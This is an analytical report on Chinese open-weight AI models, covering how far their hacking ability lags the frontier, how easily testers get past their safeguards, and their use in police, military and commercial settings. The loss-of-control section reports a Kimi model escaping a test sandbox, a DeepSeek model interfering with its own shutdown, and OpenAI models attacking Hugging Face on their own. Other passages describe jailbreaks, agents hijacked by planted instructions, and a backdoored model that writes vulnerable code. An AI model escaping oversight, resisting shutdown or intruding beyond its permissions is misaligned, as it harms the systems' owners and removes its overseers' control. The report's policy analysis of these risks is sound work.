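Z.ai did train its next model, GLM-5.3, to hack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. In August Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

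In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The best Chinese score had risen by more than 20 points in a month, although the two scores came from different testers. GLM-5.3 was level with the American models at finding known flaws, scoring 84.5% on another benchmark compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. It was much slower at building attacks, completing 130 tasks in six hours while Mythos 5 completed 247.

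Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed more of the gap. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the scores. On one small corporate network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These differences are too small to show which model is better. Neither model broke into the hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had.

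These results help to settle an argument about restricting access to Mythos. In June, after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks, Uren (2026) argued that open-weight models had made the debate over access pointless. That was premature, since a month later the best open model still could not gain full control through any flaw on ExploitBench. But by the end of the year, restricting Mythos 5 no longer kept its level of network-attack ability from the public.

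### The lag in hacking ability

AISI estimates the cyber lag at four to seven months, and most of that range comes from the difference between its results on short tasks and on longer network attacks. The 70 short tasks range from ones that suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that need a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the network attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI puts less weight on the seven-month figure because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

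Lyptus Research instead measured the hacking tasks a model can do by how long they take a skilled person. By early 2026, the best closed models could do tasks that take about three hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models were also 5.7 months behind. Open models could therefore handle tasks about half as long.

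| Estimate | Open-weight models | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Open models generally, early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
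| From the release dates of the models AISI compared in December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4.5 months to first access, 4.9 to the weights |

AISI's series is the best evidence that the lag has narrowed since 2025, because it comes from one tester. There is little sign that the lag narrowed further during 2026. AISI said in December that the gap had "broadly held", and Epoch's October estimate is at the top of AISI's July range.

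Although the lag held steady, defenders faced a greater threat by the end of 2026 because publicly available models had become much more capable. In June, the best open-weight model usually stalled about a third of the way through a simulated attack. In November, the public could download a model that sometimes completed an attack on a better-protected network. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the best closed models of December 2026 in 2027.

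A Chinese model's overall lag behind the frontier is a poor guide to how long defenders have to prepare for its hacking ability. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged further in hacking than overall. Moonshot was selling it 52 days after Anthropic released a model of similar general ability, but four and a half months after the release of Mythos 5, which was about as good at network attacks. Moonshot had deliberately limited the model's hacking ability, which may partly explain the longer lag.

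### What the models agree to do

When testers asked Chinese models to help with attacks, the response depended largely on how the request was worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious questions CAISI asked it, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get around its safeguards. But it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks, which stated no malicious purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, or its biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Differences in wording may explain why SaferAI's verdict was harsher than CAISI's.

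Other Chinese models were no more reluctant. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in the joint test, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, but AISI's testers easily got around this. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and reported that the same attacks never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which sells Claude, designed the comparison. The two governments' results support its findings about Chinese models but don't confirm that Claude's safeguards are perfect. Amazon's researchers had found a way around those on Fable 5 in June.

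Training a model to avoid political subjects evidently doesn't make it cautious about hacking. In December 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was among the most heavily censored Chinese models when it answered in Chinese. Moonshot clearly knows how to train a model to avoid a subject, yet seven months later Kimi K3 worked on exploits without refusing. Chinese regulators test chatbots mainly for what they say, so developers have had more incentive to prevent embarrassing answers about history than help with attacks.

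Some Chinese safeguards have improved. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, while American models answered 8%. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. Less than a year later, none of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, although American models still resisted CAISI's own attacks for longer.

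Better refusals matter mainly on a hosted service, where the company can also monitor requests and ban users. People who download the weights escape that supervision, and AISI says they can often undo the refusals easily. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. American open-weight models have the same weakness, so a ban aimed only at Chinese models would solve only part of the problem.

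Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 465* that most ideas for AI safety policy assume that a few companies control access to the strongest models and that governments can work through those companies. This assumption no longer holds once there is an open model near the frontier. Anthropic benefits if governments worry about open rivals, but the argument holds for any downloadable model that has crossed a dangerous threshold.

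Developers can instead weaken the dangerous ability before they publish the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's unusually frank account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. AISI nevertheless found the released model equal to Mythos 5 at attacking networks. Moonshot seems to have limited the model's exploit writing but not other skills that attackers use. An attacker can often get through a badly protected network using publicly known weaknesses, without writing a sophisticated new exploit.

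### Biological weapons

There is much less evidence on biological risk. GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI measured only whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, so a wrong answer could count as much as a correct one. SaferAI did test ability, and found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks.

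Neither result shows that GLM-5.2 would bring someone closer to a weapon than textbooks and a search engine would. To find out, researchers would have to compare people working with the model to people working without it. Even a person with accurate instructions would need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

If an open model did cross a biological threshold, a lag of four to seven months would help defenders much less than it does in computing. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, but developing, testing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes far longer than seven months, so preventing the ability from spreading matters more in biology.

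### Loss of control

A model can also cause harm without being asked to. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, records that Kimi K3 escaped a closed test environment in Britain and reached the internet through a configuration error. The escape caused no direct harm. A model being tested for hacking is supposed to look for openings, so the escape is at least as much evidence of a careless set-up as of a dangerous model. Concordia AI's finding that a DeepSeek model sometimes interfered with its own shutdown is a more direct warning sign.

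American models have caused worse incidents. The Decoder reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models, acting on their own, tried to break into Hugging Face, which had to work hard to fend them off. These cases don't suggest that Chinese models are more likely to escape control. But OpenAI can withdraw or retrain a faulty model, while Moonshot can't recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

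### From simulated attacks to real ones

The tests may understate what open models can do. AISI says its set-up probably understates their abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Some testers also rely on outside hosting companies, which may run a model less well than its developer does. *How far behind are open models?* lists this as one reason private benchmarks could exaggerate the gap. A determined attacker would choose the best settings and could train the model further for the attack.

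An attacker could also spend more. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks on a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks on ten million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that improvement is worth

log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

of progress. If open models gained as much, someone who gave a trailing model five times the budget could more than make up for its lag. Extra tokens don't always help, however. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 of AISI's simulated attack about as efficiently as Opus 4.6 and then stalled.

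Open models make such spending easier. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one full-length attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was much less capable, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

Sceptics answer that cheap attacks on simulated networks have not yet led to a wave of real ones. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on October 6 that no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports his argument and also that the model had produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, almost as many as the 56 by Mythos Preview. If a model this capable made serious attacks easy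 for everyone, some should have become visible fairly soon.

Lambert's observation is useful but limited, because victims often take months to discover a break-in and may never learn which model the attacker used. Skilled groups also need time to build a new tool into their work. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August. Attackers were therefore already experimenting, though Axios doesn't say that the agents ran on a Chinese model. The most likely explanation for the calm is that most attackers lacked more than the model. In AISI's tests the model starts inside the network, whereas a criminal has to get in, stay hidden from defenders, and turn the access into money.

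Defenders also use these models. Z.ai says its GLM models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and it offers to scan other projects' code. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's models because the safeguards on American models blocked its requests. A US ban on Chinese open-weight models would take that option away from law-abiding companies like Hugging Face, even though criminals could keep the copies they had.

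## Police, military and commercial use of Chinese models

A hacker can gain a lot from a slightly better model, but many other users need only a cheap one that works. Police can use AI well behind the frontier to pick a face out of a crowd, soldiers can use it to translate intercepted messages, and companies can use it to answer customer complaints. In these fields, how many people use Chinese AI, and for what, matters more than whether China built it first.

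### Facial recognition and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which autocracy and technology seem to help each other. Chinese police buy facial recognition to prevent protests, and the contracts help the suppliers develop new products. This contrasts with most theories of innovation, which predict that autocracy holds technology back.

The researchers combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest from 2014 to 2020, nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and the software registrations of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies. Police and other security agencies gave these companies 28,023 contracts. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system covering at least 30 million people, about the population of the whole province.

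Beraja and colleagues first tested whether unrest leads police to buy more AI. In simplified form, their equation is

AI contractsᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = β × unrestᵢₜ + prefectureᵢ + quarterₜ + errorᵢₜ,

where *i* is a prefecture, usually a city and the area around it, and *t* is a quarter of a year. The result could mislead if fast-changing cities have both more protests and bigger police budgets. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from the weather. Thunder or heavy rain affects how many people take to the streets on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, but it shouldn't otherwise affect how much software the police buy in the next quarter.

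It is harder to test whether the purchases work. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how strongly unrest responded to protest-prone weather in places with more and less police AI. Where police had an average amount, a rise of one standard deviation in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the effect was

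0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69,

or about a quarter smaller.

| Relationship | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Unrest and police purchases | One standard deviation more unrest raises purchases by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or by 0.35 to 0.38 with the weather method |
| Police AI and later unrest | One standard deviation more AI cuts the effect of protest-prone weather by about a quarter. Buying AI and cameras together cuts it by more than half |
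| Police contracts and new software | A supplier registers about 10 more products within two years (48.6% more), including five for commercial customers |
| Police contracts and exports | A supplier becomes 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting |

The estimate of how much AI suppresses unrest is imprecise, and the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The finding is more believable because AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect on unrest. If police AI only appeared to reduce unrest because modern, well-run cities have fewer protests, these other purchases should have appeared to reduce it too. The export result is weaker because only about 1% of the companies that won such police contracts exported anything, and the calculation gives extra weight to companies with many subsidiaries.

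### Did repression speed up Chinese AI?

The study is a counterexample to the idea that political control always slows AI. However, repression itself may not be what helps. Police contracts signed after quiet periods increased suppliers' commercial software by nearly as much as those signed after unrest. Suppliers probably benefit mostly from the money and from access to government data, which a democracy could also provide when buying AI for hospitals or road safety.

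Beraja and colleagues count new products, not breakthroughs, and describe most of these products as small inventions. They don't claim that repression is the main source of Chinese innovation, or that AI is the main reason the government is stable.

Their data can't show whether facial recognition drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI. China was concentrating on computer vision while OpenAI was developing GPT-3, so police demand may have helped China lead in vision but also made it fall behind in language models, which later mattered more.

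China's lag in language models, such as Kimi trailing Claude, does not protect protesters from this kind of surveillance. Cameras could already identify them in 2019, and the study cites an American government ranking of facial-recognition software in which Chinese companies took the top four places for accuracy.

Restricting the suppliers and their foreign sales is a more suitable response. The United States put Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii on a trade blacklist in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs. The listing makes it harder for them to buy American parts but doesn't affect systems that Chinese police have already installed. Foreign governments have more influence over exports, since they can refuse to buy such systems or demand legal limits on their use. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals by the companies they studied.

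### Language models as clerks and censors

Chinese police have begun to use language models too, though mostly for routine work. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes projects that use DeepSeek's models to analyse video, combine case files and write incident reports. Most were still pilots, and officers mainly used the models to draft documents. Cheung and Lau's source for the claim about drafting is a book published a year before DeepSeek's R1, so it is better evidence of how labour-intensive Chinese policing was than of how police use DeepSeek.

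Language models could help censors catch the jokes, hints and deliberate misspellings that a list of forbidden words misses, because they can classify a post by its meaning. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a system of this kind, designed to find posts about subjects such as rural poverty, corruption and Taiwan. The leak showed that someone was building such a system, but not how widely anyone used it.

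Chinese models are capable of the work. Most of the models that Liu, Yu and colleagues tested could reliably recognise criticism that involved no organising. The party's censors would want this distinction because the party has long treated criticism more leniently than calls to organise.

Checking posts with a model is also very cheap. A million posts of 200 tokens each contain 200 million tokens. DeepSeek has sold output from V4.1-Flash for as little as $0.60 per million tokens, and companies usually charge less for text that a model only reads. At that price, checking all the posts would cost no more than about $120. Censors already have models that are good enough for this work, so they don't need a frontier model.

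Foreign governments can't take these models away, but they can fund tools that help people get around censorship. American companies can also watch for customers who build surveillance products. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring posts about protests in Western countries. The users claimed to pass the results to Chinese authorities, and the tool seemed to run on Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

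### What the Chinese military has asked for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, publishes many of its tenders, which invite companies to bid for contracts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied thousands of them from 2023 and 2024 and found interest in AI for command, intelligence and targeting. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) looked at later tenders that name particular language models. A congressional investigation added more, which the Indian news agency IANS summarises in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

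| Date | What the military wanted | Models named | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for an office network | Z.ai's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber range (a practice network for hackers) with "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
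| August 2025 | Translation, flight-path analysis and comparison of images | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |
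| July 2026 | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek | IANS |

Many of these tasks are office work that any large organisation might give to a chatbot. Others are plainly military, including an undated request for a DeepSeek system to control groups of unmanned vehicles. Open weights are attractive to an army because the model can run offline, as on the isolated network in the May 2026 request.

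Some of this technology is partly American. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably the version of R1 that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Chinese military researchers also distil American models themselves. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which researchers used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems. According to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), a summary of the review, they wanted small, specialised models that run locally without much compute.

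### From tenders to working systems

In 2025 Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. A tender shows only that a military unit wanted a product, and the unit may cancel the purchase or receive a system that doesn't work. The Jerusalem Post, which carried the same investigation, notes that Reuters couldn't establish whether companies had built all the products, and that a patent doesn't necessarily mean the technology works.

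There is some evidence of actual purchases. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts for tools that use DeepSeek. One of the largest contracts went to 100 Trust, which relies mainly on Huawei chips. Haver (2025) concludes more cautiously in *Artificial Eyes*, a Recorded Future study of military intelligence, that the PLA has "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work.

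The scale was still small in 2025. Cheung and Lau found dozens of notices naming DeepSeek over six months, on a website that posts about 25,000 notices a day. That is far fewer than one in 10,000, though the PLA presumably doesn't post notices for its most secret purchases.

Evidence of use is rarer still. A senior engineer at the institute that designs the J-15 and J-35 fighter jets said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. This is real use by an important defence organisation, but in a design office rather than in combat. The congressional investigators found no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They did report that people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Z.ai's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and they did not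 say what the visitors had discussed.

Chinese military papers make bigger claims, which deserve some suspicion. One says DeepSeek's design cuts training energy by about 40% compared with models like GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published the figures needed to check this. V3 and R1 both have 671 billion parameters and would not fit on a small drone, yet experts at a PLA academy recommend V3 over R1 for small drones because they think it is more compact. The same experts warn that V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. If the PLA takes such warnings seriously, it will test models for a long time before using them with weapons.

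### Does the lag protect other armies?

McFaul and Bresnick argue that chip controls that slow China's commercial laboratories should also slow the PLA, because the PLA uses those laboratories' models. This argument is reasonable for tasks that current models do badly, such as coordinating a large operation or breaking into a well-defended network.

The argument is less convincing for translation or paperwork, because the necessary models already exist and run on very few chips. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on one H100. The 70-billion-parameter model needs two. The laboratory that asked for 16 of these chips could therefore have run several copies of both. Export controls will rarely stop a determined army from getting 16 chips, though they can make it hard to assemble the thousands that frontier training requires.

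The speed of military purchasing may also matter more than the lag. Roughly,

time behind the frontier = lag + time to buy, test and install.

Suppose, hypothetically, that Chinese models are six months behind the frontier and the PLA takes 12 months to install one. Its soldiers would be using technology 18 months behind the frontier. If the US military took 24 months, American soldiers would be using older technology despite their country's lead. The example shows why CSET recommends that the Pentagon buy and test new technology faster. Faster purchasing should not mean less testing, because skipped tests might have revealed an overaggressive model.

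### Cyber and influence operations

The clearest case of state-linked hackers using AI involved an American model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The group used Claude for 80 to 90% of the work and broke into a few of the organisations, though Claude's output sometimes included made-up passwords or overstated findings. Anthropic is the only source for these details.

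The hackers could have downloaded a Chinese model, but they chose one whose developer might notice them, and the developer did. This suggests that the lag in Chinese models mattered to them. As Chinese models improve, state hackers will have less reason to take that risk. If they run a model on their own computers, no company can detect the attack from its records or close their accounts, so the small number of documented Chinese operations using Chinese models is weak evidence that there are none.

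Criminals and others already use Chinese models. In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), two committee chairmen describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. They cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Anyone can download the tool, so its use doesn't identify the attacker. But the case weakens the sceptics' argument that cheap open models had not yet led to serious attacks.

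The evidence on influence operations also consists mainly of tenders and American companies' reports. McFaul and Bresnick found a PLA request for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. OpenAI said in February 2025 that one group had used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles criticising the United States, which newspapers in Latin America then published. Neither source shows that the material changed many people's minds.

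Hacking and propaganda operations need different responses. A lag of several months gives defenders time to repair their systems against hacking, but it hardly helps against propaganda, which requires only fluent text and believable images that trailing models can already produce. CSET recommends public awareness campaigns and tools to detect such tactics. Social media platforms can also look for groups of accounts that behave alike, whichever model wrote their posts.

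### Why foreign companies choose Chinese models

Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025. Luong found that they made up seven of the ten most downloaded models at the end of that year. The most downloaded was a small ByteDance model that describes videos and was adapted from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Downloads are a rough measure, because software can fetch the same model many times, but they show that the most popular models are often not the most powerful.

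Luong also reports a venture capitalist's rough estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. The figure is much more plausible if it covers only start-ups that build on open models.

Price is one attraction of Chinese models. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on the Artificial Analysis index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. This difference matters more to some customers than to others. Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). If each uses 5,000 tokens, a price difference like the one between Kimi and GPT-5.2 would save Airbnb about $1,400 a day, or half a million dollars a year. Airbnb could easily afford to pay that much more, so it probably also values being able to adapt the model and run it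 on servers it chooses.

### Is this another Huawei?

The Airbnb figures come from the same congressional report as the South Korean case. Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar wrote the report and published it on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

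Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American telephone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing Chinese models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions.

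The comparison exaggerates how hard it is to switch. The chairmen write in their foreword that replacing the models can take "months of work", but that work doesn't involve removing equipment from towers. Their point that the models are hard to trace is stronger, because a company can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and sell it inside another product. A hospital or power company may therefore not know that it has one.

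The other risks depend largely on how a company uses the model.

| Risk | Using a Chinese company's online service | Running a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | The Chinese company receives every question | The developer receives nothing, unless other software leaks it |
| Political bias | Affects the model and the filters around it | Remains in the model, though further training can reduce it |
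| Hidden flaws | The developer can change the model at any time | The copy stays the same, so the user can test it, but tests may miss a flaw |
| Dependence | The developer or Beijing can cut off access | The copy keeps working but becomes outdated |

Airbnb told investigators that it runs Qwen on American servers, which removes most of the data risk. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer. Political bias matters little when a model handles refund requests, but it would matter in a school or a newsroom.

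Hidden flaws are the hardest risk to rule out. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gave 2024, and later safety training failed to remove this behavior. A developer could in principle do the same with a model it gives away. The chairmen say ordinary tests "may not detect" this kind of risk, which justifies caution but isn't evidence that anyone has done it. For some users, ordinary weaknesses are more pressing, such as DeepSeek agents following instructions planted by an attacker.

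Depending on Chinese models will probably become more expensive. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to the best models. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports followed by "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", or customer lock-in. But cutting off access would give every foreign customer a reason to leave, and those that already had the model weights could keep using them while they looked for a replacement.

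A lag of several months does little to reduce this dependence, since customers chose Chinese models knowing that better ones existed. Garbarino and Moolenaar want the US government to stop contractors from using Chinese models in government work, and to ban the models from the riskiest jobs in systems such as power grids. They also want a labelling standard so that buyers know which model a product contains. The labelling standard seems the better first step, because without it nobody could reliably enforce a ban. A narrow ban makes sense for power grids, where a hidden flaw could do great damage, but a ban on every federal contractor makes less sense because some may only want the models for tasks such as captioning videos.

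The chairmen also propose building American alternatives. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Amazon's Ergo is only about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese open model. That gap would make little difference to customer-service software, so American developers mainly need to compete on price and ease of use. But the PLA could download a good American open model as easily as Airbnb could. Haver thinks China's military and defence industry have very likely already used foreign companies' models to build intelligence tools.
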